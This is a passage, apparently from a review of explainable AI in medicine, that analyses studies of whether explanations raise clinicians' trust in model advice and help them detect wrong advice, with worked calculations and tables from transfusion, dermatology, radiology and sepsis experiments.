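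A doctor at the bedside would still need a quick way to check a surprising number. Researchers could test whether lineage provides one by adding duplicate records to simulated cases and giving only some doctors a link to the original results. They could then compare how many duplicates each group found and how long it took.

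## Finding out whether explanations win clinicians' trust

A doctor who gets an alert about the invented 72-year-old rarely has time to trace four lactate results back to the laboratory. The doctor has to decide whether to act, usually based on only a score and perhaps an explanation. Developers often hope the explanation will make doctors trust the score more. Researchers have tested this many times with mixed results, partly because they measure trust in different ways.

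### Measuring trust

Most studies measure trust with questionnaires, and some rely on a single statement. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that used SHAP and a language model to explain predictions about heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the report "increases trust" in the prediction. This is weak evidence because all 12 saw the same explained reports, and the study did not compare them with predictions alone. The wording also invites agreement. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists similar items from other studies, such as "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results".

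Longer scales reduce this problem by mixing positive and negative statements. The trust scale in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) includes both "I can trust the system" and "I distrust the system", so people who agree with everything do not get a high score. But the scale also has an item on familiarity with how the system works, and a doctor can be very familiar with a bad system.

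Other studies ask clinicians whether they would use the system. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten participants compared three kinds of explanation with a black box for judging how far a cancer has spread. On a five-point scale, where 3 meant they were no more likely to adopt the explained system, the median was 5.0 for feature attributions and 4.5 for explanations based on medical concepts. When asked how useful the explanations were, participants reversed the order, giving attributions a median of 3.5 and concepts 4.0. Their answers were also hypothetical, since nobody had to use the system on a busy ward.

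Researchers can instead observe what clinicians do. The simplest measure is acceptance, the share of decisions that match the advice, but this includes clinicians who would have made the same decision anyway. Weight of advice avoids this by recording a decision before and after the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose a surgeon first orders 2 units of blood, the software recommends 4, and the surgeon changes the order to 3. The weight of advice is (3 − 2) ÷ (4 − 2) = 0.5. A surgeon who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

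If the surgeon's first order is 4, the formula divides by zero, so the average can cover only cases where the surgeon and the software disagreed. If the first order is 3, the surgeon cannot order half a unit more, so will usually score 0 or 1. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that every surgeon compromised, or that half accepted the advice and half rejected it.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which stated trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), physicians' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

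None of these measures shows whether the trust was deserved. The surgeon who moved from 2 units to 3 has a weight of advice of 0.5 whether the patient needed 4 units, in which case the change improved the order, or 2, in which case the original order was correct. This matters because, according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

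### The blood-transfusion experiment

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) is one of the more informative experiments because it measured both behaviour and opinions. It recruited 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They decided on each written case, saw the software's advice, then decided again.

The advice came in three formats: the result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. In an invented example, the SHAP values might show that a low haemoglobin level raised the recommended order by one unit. The clinical explanation might add that the patient is already anaemic and that this operation often causes heavy bleeding.

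Each format had six cases. The participants used all three formats, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one of them. The average scores were:

| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | About 0.5 | About 0.6 | About 0.7 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (8 to 40) | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
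| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

SHAP improved every score, and the clinical explanation improved them further. The satisfaction scores are the least surprising, since the result alone gave participants no explanation. The extra text did not make the system seem more complicated. Participants' average agreement that it was "unnecessarily complex" stayed just below 2 out of 5 in all three formats, while their confidence in using it rose from 2.75 to 3.49.

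The effect on decisions varied with seniority. Judging by the averages, the sample contained 11 faculty members, nine fellows (doctors in advanced specialist training) and 43 residents (doctors earlier in their training).

| Weight of advice | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

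Faculty members gave the unexplained result the least weight, but they gave it as much weight as residents did when it came with the full explanation. SHAP accounted for more than half of the increase among faculty, while residents responded more to the clinical text. The change among fellows was not statistically significant, but a sample of nine is too small to rule out an effect.

A comparison of departments shows again why researchers should not rely on questionnaires alone. With the full explanation instead of the result alone, trust scores rose by 5.9 points in surgical departments and 6.9 in emergency departments. The weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83 among the emergency staff, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 among the surgical staff, a change that could easily be due to chance. The groups were small, with about 20 surgical and 14 emergency staff, but a researcher who had only the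 trust scores would have concluded that the explanations worked about equally well in both.

The experiment's biggest limitation is that it measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which shows whether the final orders were better for patients. The abstract reports no separate results for correct and incorrect advice. Suppose 80% of the advice was correct. Clinicians who gave correct advice a weight of 0.9 and incorrect advice a weight of 0.1 would give an average weight of 0.74. Clinicians who gave all advice a weight of 0.74 would have the same average but would be much more likely to harm patients. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a clinical explanation makes advice more persuasive, but it does not establish that clinicians became better at judging the advice.

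It also doesn't show why the clinical text was persuasive. The text always appeared with SHAP and might have worked just as well alone. Clinicians may also have responded to familiar medical language, whether or not it described the model's calculation. Researchers could test this by adding equally fluent text with no information about the model.

### Mixed results across studies

The 2024 review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, covered experiments and surveys published by March 2023. Of the 778 articles it screened, only ten had measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation, and three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion.

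Five of the ten studies had positive results, but the studies differ too much to be given equal weight. One of the three without a positive result included only two physicians. Of the five positive studies, one did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Another surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered the AI more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. This is a correlation, and physicians who already liked the AI may have been more willing to call it explainable. In a third, about 70% of pathology professionals agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but this relies on their own account of why their opinion changed.

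In the largest experiment in the review, 223 physicians saw chest X-rays with and without annotations, and the annotations had little or no effect on trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies. They also noted that none of the studies examined how much trust would be appropriate.

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding explanations also did not significantly change clinicians' trust, satisfaction or understanding. Between 57% and 74% had already given positive answers about the model's output alone, which left less room for improvement. Participants who most wanted to know which features had contributed to the output tended to find it least helpful without an explanation, so an average across all participants could hide a benefit for them.

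*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) shows how a study's design can make explanations appear to increase trust. Clinicians used four versions of a system for diagnosing breast cancer, with different levels of explanation. Trust in the other three versions did not differ significantly from trust in the first, but trust in all four was higher than the participants' trust in AI before the experiment. If the researchers had tested only the most popular version and compared trust before and after, they might have credited the explanation with an increase that came from simply using the system.

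An explanation's format can also matter more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a form of occlusion that removes one feature at a time. For our patient's two-feature model, occlusion would give lactate 20 percentage points and the test count 14, whereas SHAP gives them 15 and 9. Members of the public and medical students reported more trust in occlusion overall. But when the researchers took format into account, the only clear difference was between occlusion written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart. The participants seem to have preferred reading sentences. A study that compares a SHAP chart with a written explanation, as the transfusion experiment partly did, may be measuring the same preference.

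### What else makes clinicians trust a system

An explanation is one of many reasons a clinician might trust or distrust software. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate their trust in AI in 16 clinical scenarios. The scenarios varied in eight ways. Three concerned results: the system's stated accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis. The other five were interface familiarity, explainability, agreement among the clinical team, supervision and personalization.

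Explainability had a much larger effect on trust (coefficient 0.63) than stated accuracy did (0.10). Familiarity with the interface (0.71) and agreement within the team (0.64) had effects similar to that of explainability. Five of the eight characteristics did not concern results, and together they accounted for 80.3% of the total size of the effects. That percentage somewhat exaggerates the contrast with the other three, because the five would have accounted for 62.5% even if all eight had mattered equally.

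Clinicians may still consider accuracy important despite these figures, because the size of each effect depends on how much the scenarios varied. For example, a change in accuracy from 90% to 95% would probably affect trust less than a change from 60% to 95%. Participants also read about accuracy instead of experiencing it, and a doctor who had seen a system make several bad mistakes might react much more strongly. But the result is worrying because hospitals often choose software from written descriptions, and a developer could win trust in an inaccurate model by adding explanations and a familiar layout.

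Clinicians give a different answer when researchers ask them directly. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as reasons to trust or distrust AI. The two studies used different samples, and evidence from a clinical trial differs from an accuracy figure in a scenario. Even so, people may sincerely believe validation matters most to them and still respond more to an explanation when they judge a particular system.

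Even a faithful explanation may not earn a doctor's trust. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), students and doctors judged explanations of medical models and were told how faithful each one was. The students, who were laypeople in this setting, tended to base their trust on faithfulness, while the doctors based theirs on whether the explanation matched their own medical knowledge. The doctors' test is better suited to judging a colleague than a model, which may have learned something quite different from medicine.

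Trust may also change as clinicians gain experience. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, studied 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, who tried a prototype designed to warn when treatment was likely to stop controlling the virus. It used LIME to show which features had influenced a prediction. Participants said their trust was conditional and would develop over time. But the prototype had no running model and showed fixed risk levels for three example patients, so they could not learn from experience whether its warnings were right. The study is evidence about what clinicians expect from such a system, but only a longer trial could show how their trust changes.

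### When clinicians want an explanation

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, clinicians said their need for an explanation depended on the decision. One nurse saw less need for a complex explanation when software suggests a bed for a patient than when it diagnoses a pneumonia that could be mistaken for chronic lung disease. Seven participants thought explanations could help them when they were overloaded or could prompt a safety check. Two thought junior staff needed explanations most. In the transfusion experiment, however, the full explanation increased the weight of advice more among faculty (by 0.39) than among residents (by 0.22), who had given the unexplained result more weight to begin with.

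Clinicians who want explanations do not always read them. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews with 16 physicians and pharmacists who prescribed cancer drugs. Some skipped the explanations because they took too long, seemed repetitive or had little to do with the case. Others misunderstood them or looked only for support for a decision they had already made. The researchers suggested slowing clinicians down, such as by asking them to confirm a decision before it takes effect. The delay might make them think, but a doctor who receives dozens of alerts a day could soon learn to click through without reading.

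Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical details and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use the output in their work. The clinicians also relied largely on institutions to determine whether a system was trustworthy, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with its errors, a problem that better explanations would not solve.

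### The formats they prefer

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, found that they liked bar charts and line graphs they could understand at a glance. They wanted related features grouped together, the most important ones first, and the patient's actual results beside the prediction. They preferred risks as whole-number percentages and were confused by decimals, negative numbers and totals other than 100%.

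Ordinary SHAP output does not fit these preferences well. Our patient's shares of 15 and 9 percentage points add up to the predicted 34% only if the display also includes the average risk of 10%. A designer could convert the shares into 63% for lactate and 37% for the test count, which add up to 100%, but a hurried doctor could mistake 63% for the patient's risk. This conversion also fails when some features lower the prediction, because their shares are negative.

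Even so, clinicians often prefer SHAP to the alternatives. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that would warn of worsening heart failure. They saw the same prediction, based on seven clinical measurements, explained with SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was intuitive. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting possible actions, although the researchers warn clinicians to be careful about basing treatment on them. They found anchors too superficial. The researchers recommend showing a quick overview first and letting clinicians open more detail.

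The same paper describes an earlier experiment, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, in which ten clinicians also favoured SHAP, mainly because it seemed simple. The experiment compared SHAP with another post-hoc method and with a Bayesian network, an inherently interpretable model that represents how features depend on one another. An explanation taken directly from a model's structure is more likely to be faithful, but this result suggests it may not be easier to read. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and a different interpretable model, such as a short points score, might have done better.

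When AI diagnoses medical images, clinicians seem to like explanations that combine pictures and words. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. They rated a box drawn around the suspicious area, together with a written report, highest for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. These ratings can help a designer choose a display, but half of the participants also trusted false diagnoses.

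### Why some clinicians cannot use SHAP

A clear chart does not help a doctor who does not know what the features it shows mean. Researchers studied this problem with a tool being developed to detect cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle and sometimes fat, in people with lung cancer. Doctors can currently identify cachexia only after symptoms appear. The tool would look for earlier signs in PET/CT scans, which combine images of the body's structure with images of how its tissues use sugar.

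The researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy and showed them a SHAP explanation for an imaginary patient. Seven considered an explanation essential, four thought it would be nice to have, and two gave answers that did not address the question. Some had at first misunderstood the word "explanation". One thought it meant advice about the patient's nutrition, and another thought it meant training in how to use the tool.

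Most of the clinicians were not familiar with the features in the SHAP display. Only the nuclear medicine specialists, who work with these scans, said they could use the features meaningfully. The oncologists and palliative care doctors, who would have to discuss the result with patients, could not. Asking clinicians only whether they wanted an explanation would not have revealed this.

One physician wanted an explanation in order to check whether somebody had entered the wrong weight. SHAP can help if weight is one of the features, because the doctor knows roughly what the patient weighs. But few oncologists could tell whether a measurement from a PET/CT scan was wrong. They would need to ask a nuclear medicine specialist, and the researchers suggest that such tools may shift decisions from the doctors who treat patients to those who interpret images. Developers could instead write the explanation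 in terms of appetite and weight loss, but it would be unfaithful if the model had used only the scan.

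## Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

To test whether explanations help clinicians rely on a model appropriately, researchers have to show clinicians both right and wrong advice, with and without an explanation, and score the cases with right advice separately from those with wrong advice. Many experiments leave out part of this design and report a single accuracy figure.

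That figure can be misleading. Suppose a model gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases, and clinicians are right 60% of the time when they don't follow it. Without an explanation, clinicians follow 70% of the advice. With an explanation, they follow 90%, because it makes all the advice more persuasive, whether right or wrong.

| Correct answers | Clinicians follow 70% | Clinicians follow 90% |
|---|---|---|
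| In the 80 cases with right advice | 80 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 70.4 | 80 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 76.8 |
| In the 20 cases with wrong advice | 20 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 3.6 | 20 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| In all 100 cases | 74 | 78 |

A paper could truthfully report that the explanation raised accuracy by four points, even though clinicians now get only a third as many cases right when the model's advice is wrong. Clinicians in this example are right 60% of the time on their own, so following more advice raises their overall accuracy whenever the advice is right more often than that. The same explanation would therefore look helpful with a model more accurate than the clinicians and harmful with a less accurate one.

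The cases with wrong advice must include some that clinicians can get right on their own, because otherwise the advice cannot make their decisions worse. The errors should also resemble those of real models. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested doctors with invented advice, and the unsafe advice recommended extreme overdoses or underdoses. The paper acknowledges that this could overestimate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice, since an extreme dose is easier to spot than a slightly wrong one.

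The antidepressant experiment in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* had most of the features this test needs. Clinicians saw written cases with no recommendation, a recommendation for the drug that five experts rated best, or a recommendation for a drug the experts rated a poor choice, and the researchers varied the form of explanation. According to Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the explanations did not keep the poor recommendations from misleading clinicians.

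### Heat maps and a biased model

Regulators' calls for explanations as a protection against model errors motivated the largest test with clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

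Each participant judged two cases without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps explaining the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| Support | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
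|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The harm from the biased model was almost four times as large as the benefit from the standard model. On these figures, a hospital using the standard model without explanations would lose the whole benefit if one patient in five received biased predictions instead.

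Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or made matters slightly worse. They failed as a safeguard, because even a 7.2-point recovery would leave clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI. This is not very surprising, since a map over the lungs can look reasonable even when the diagnosis is wrong.

Comparing two models is not quite the same as comparing right and wrong advice, since a standard model also makes mistakes. It is still much more informative than testing only a good model, which would have produced only the 4.4-point result.

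### Written explanations for lay people and physicians

Language models can explain their output in fluent prose rather than heat maps, which could make their explanations either more useful or more dangerous. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

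The lay participants looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each was melanoma or harmless. The model was wrong about two of them. Every participant saw its prediction and level of confidence, and some also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

| What lay people saw | Change when the model was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
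|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

This is almost exactly the pattern in the invented example. The displays are in the same order in all three columns, so the one that helped most when the advice was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations did best overall because the model was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so they would have done worse overall if the model had been wrong on more than about 42% of the images.

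The written explanations rarely described signs that were not in the picture. More often, they cited real criteria that the mole only partly met. For example, when the model mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, the text cited its mismatched halves. Poor explanations were persuasive too, and when the model was right, lay people did better with low-quality text than with low-quality heat maps or similar images.

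### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

The physicians had a harder task. They looked at photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses, with no list of options except auto-complete for 445 diseases. The model was right in about 79% of their cases. Its advice raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 11.5% to about 33%. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

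The physicians got only 11.5% of cases right without help, so they had little accuracy to lose. This weakens Xu and colleagues' conclusion that physicians are resilient to wrong advice, and Zewe's stronger claim, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians "caught AI errors". The 153 physicians saw about 380 cases with wrong advice between them. If they were as accurate on those as on the rest, they would have got only about 44 right without help, or 11 for each of the four displays. Even if wrong advice had spoiled all those answers, their accuracy would have fallen by 11.5 points at most. Lay people started near 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

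The physicians also made limited use of the model's correct answers. The model was right in about 79 of 100 cases, but they put the correct diagnosis first in only about 33. They often listed it second or third, since the share with the correct diagnosis anywhere among the three rose from 16.1% to about 60%. Some of their apparent resistance to the model's errors may therefore have been a general reluctance to put its answer first.

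To allow for the difficulty of the task, the researchers also gave it to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the model was right, and found that students were more often deferential than physicians. This supports the idea that experience protects doctors, but the measure is weak when the task is so hard. A physician who ignored the advice and was right 11.5% of the time would get two wrong-advice cases wrong 78% of the time, and would count as deferential. The study also found that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice, but less accurate people are more likely to fit the definition even if they ignore the model.

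Of the four displays, the bare prediction improved the physicians' accuracy most and the written explanation least, though the difference could easily be due to chance. But physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). This may be more useful than it seems, because a doctor who knows which diagnoses are likely to be wrong can ask a colleague about them.

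The experiment is strong evidence that fluent explanations mislead lay people, but it does not settle whether they mislead physicians. A fairer test would use conditions that physicians diagnose correctly about 70% of the time, and would make the model wrong on some of them.

### Step-by-step explanations in radiology

Radiologists in another experiment started from a much higher level. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step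 reasoning.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the reasons that accompanied the wrong diagnosis were themselves correct.

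The step-by-step group did best, beating the plain-diagnosis group by 7.2 points. However, GPT-4 also diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step, a gain of five points in accuracy, so this group received better advice as well as more explanation. If GPT-4 otherwise got the same cases wrong in both formats, that one case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

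Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in two ways. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. They note that this excludes the cases where the format mattered most. When they kept every case and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, the step-by-step group was still ahead, with odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times those of the plain-diagnosis group. With only 20 cases, though, this adjustment cannot fully separate the effect of a format from the peculiarities of the few cases it got wrong.

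The paper concludes that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Its figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who read the reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They followed correct advice slightly more often than that group, but the experiment did not find that they caught more mistakes.

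Even these rates are imperfect, because a radiologist might make the same mistake as GPT-4 without being influenced by it. Each format also failed on a different set of cases. The fairest comparison would be with how often the control group gave the same wrong answers on those cases.

The result for the list is more worrying because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses so that they don't fix on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses. This can explain only part of the result, because in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down the list.

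### Prescribing without a known right answer

For many treatment decisions, nobody can say afterwards which choice was right. Nagendran and colleagues studied one such decision, how to treat sepsis in intensive care. They asked 86 doctors to each choose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a simple display of the most important features.

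The AI recommendation alone moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose without advice. With the explanation added, the dose moved by 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose moved by the same amount in both conditions. Doctors took 79 seconds per case with the recommendation alone and 83 with the explanation added, a difference that could be due to chance.

This result does not always hold, since explanations increased the weight that doctors gave to advice in the blood-transfusion experiment. In the present experiment, several doctors remarked that the displayed features did not seem physiologically plausible. The recommendation alone may also have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. In either case, the experiment measured influence and could not measure errors.

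Nagendran and colleagues also found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how closely they followed the advice that came with them. This result is further evidence against relying on questionnaires.

### Explanations from the model's own structure

The explanations in these experiments came mostly from post-hoc methods or language models. Rudin's argument for inherently interpretable models gives reason to hope that clinicians would catch errors better with explanations that come from the model's own calculation.

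Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested such a model on nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor. It was a version of the prototype network ProtoPNet, adapted to use an ultrasound image of the fetus's head to estimate how far the pregnancy had advanced. The explanation came from the model's own structure, because it showed the comparisons with training images that the network had used. But it was incomplete, because the researchers showed only the four most important prototypes. They had removed small weights from the model, which increased the top four's share of the reasoning from 42% to 80%.

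The participants judged 65 images without help, 65 with the model's estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and the explanation. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and then to 14.3 with the explanation. The second drop was too small to distinguish from chance, and since the explanation always came last, practice could also account for it. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

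Individual results varied widely around the averages. Six participants became more accurate with the explanation, two of them by about seven days, and four became less accurate, two by more than four days. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were generally right, unlike the doctors in the sepsis experiment. One participant found the heat maps and boxes confusing because they often seemed unrelated to the test image. Another felt they needed no explanation beyond proof that the model was accurate.

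The study also proposed a way to score reliance when answers are numbers. Suppose a pregnancy has lasted 210 days, a sonographer first estimates 190, and the model estimates 204. The model is closer, so moving towards its estimate is appropriate and ignoring it is under-reliance. If the model had estimated 240, moving towards it would have been over-reliance. By this measure, participants relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images when shown the estimate alone and 69.2% when also shown the explanation, a difference that could again be due to chance. This score, too, is high for people who always copy an accurate model.

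*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes one experiment with a ProtoPNet in which prototype explanations improved clinicians' accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in both cases. Even an explanation that accurately reflects how the model works can therefore lead a doctor to accept the model's mistake.

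None of these experiments compares an inherently interpretable model with an explained black box. Nicolson and colleagues used the same network with and without its explanation. Because post-hoc methods dominate the existing studies, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) recommends this comparison for future research. Researchers have therefore not directly tested whether the central recommendation in the debate over interpretable models helps clinicians catch errors.

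Researchers could run such a test with the deterioration models by training an additive model and boosted trees on the same records, then picking patients to whom both give nearly the same risk. Some of those risks should be wrong for a reason that a doctor could discover, such as lactate tests that the pipeline counted twice. One group of doctors would see the additive model's own contributions, another would see SHAP values for the boosted trees, and a third would see only the risk. Since the predictions would match, any difference in the number of errors caught would come from the explanations. The two displays might both be bar charts with similar numbers, in which case doctors at the bedside could gain little from the interpretable model, even if it made the developers' work much easier.

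### What the reviews found

Haag's meta-analysis gives the best estimate of how much explanations help on average, although it covers people in general, not only clinicians. It combined 33 studies in which participants chose between options with a known right answer. AI with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but by only 0.09 compared with AI without explanations (0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, these gains would be about six points and one point.

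Even this small average effect may be an overestimate, because studies at high risk of bias reported an effect of 0.28 and those at low risk 0.05. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly in their effects. Haag did not analyse correct and incorrect advice separately, so an average near zero could mean that explanations have no effect, or that they help when the advice is correct and do comparable harm when it is wrong.

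*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals, each with at least 30 participants. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, two found harm, and six found no effect, including the experiment with biased models. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones, but it fits Haag's estimate.

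Wrong AI advice reduced clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies in the review. In three studies, explanations reduced performance further by persuading clinicians to accept more of the wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted or understood the AI less when it explained a wrong answer, which is what a good explanation should achieve. Experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice in two studies. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers measure attitudes, decisions and performance together, which only five of the 45 studies did.

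Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of medical imaging and found more favourable results. Of the 34 that measured decisions or accuracy, 23 reported a positive effect. But the review allowed comparisons with no AI, so this count mixes the benefit of explanations with the benefit of the predictions. In one of the positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with AI predictions and heat maps. The 0.8-point difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

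Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 86% of the cases it had misclassified. In the other, a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy. Both studies that found a protective effect used displays designed to make the AI's advice harder to accept. One display slowed clinicians down, and the other presented contrasting explanations.

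Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys and simulations. In the one real-time trial in the imaging review, 45 emergency physicians used an accurate model with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Jackson and colleagues describe similar results elsewhere. Clinicians rejected AI recommendations that conflicted with what they already thought, and patients' outcomes stayed the same. In practice, the more common problem may be that clinicians ignore good advice.

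### Committing to a diagnosis first

If explanations do not reliably expose errors, a hospital can change when doctors see the model's advice. In a human-first system, the doctor records a diagnosis before the software shows its own. A doctor who has already written down "heart failure" will at least notice that the model's diagnosis of pneumonia is different, while one who sees "pneumonia" first may never think of heart failure.

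Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to judge each image before or after seeing the model's answer. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the model's answer first. For lay people, the average increase across all displays was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers call this clear evidence for letting the human go first. That seems too strong, since their measure of deference labels many inaccurate physicians as deferential by chance. Once participants had seen the same information, the order made no significant difference to their final accuracy.

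Other evidence favours showing the AI's recommendation first. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found better performance when clinicians saw it before making their own assessment. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy but late ones had little effect, because doctors had already settled on an answer.

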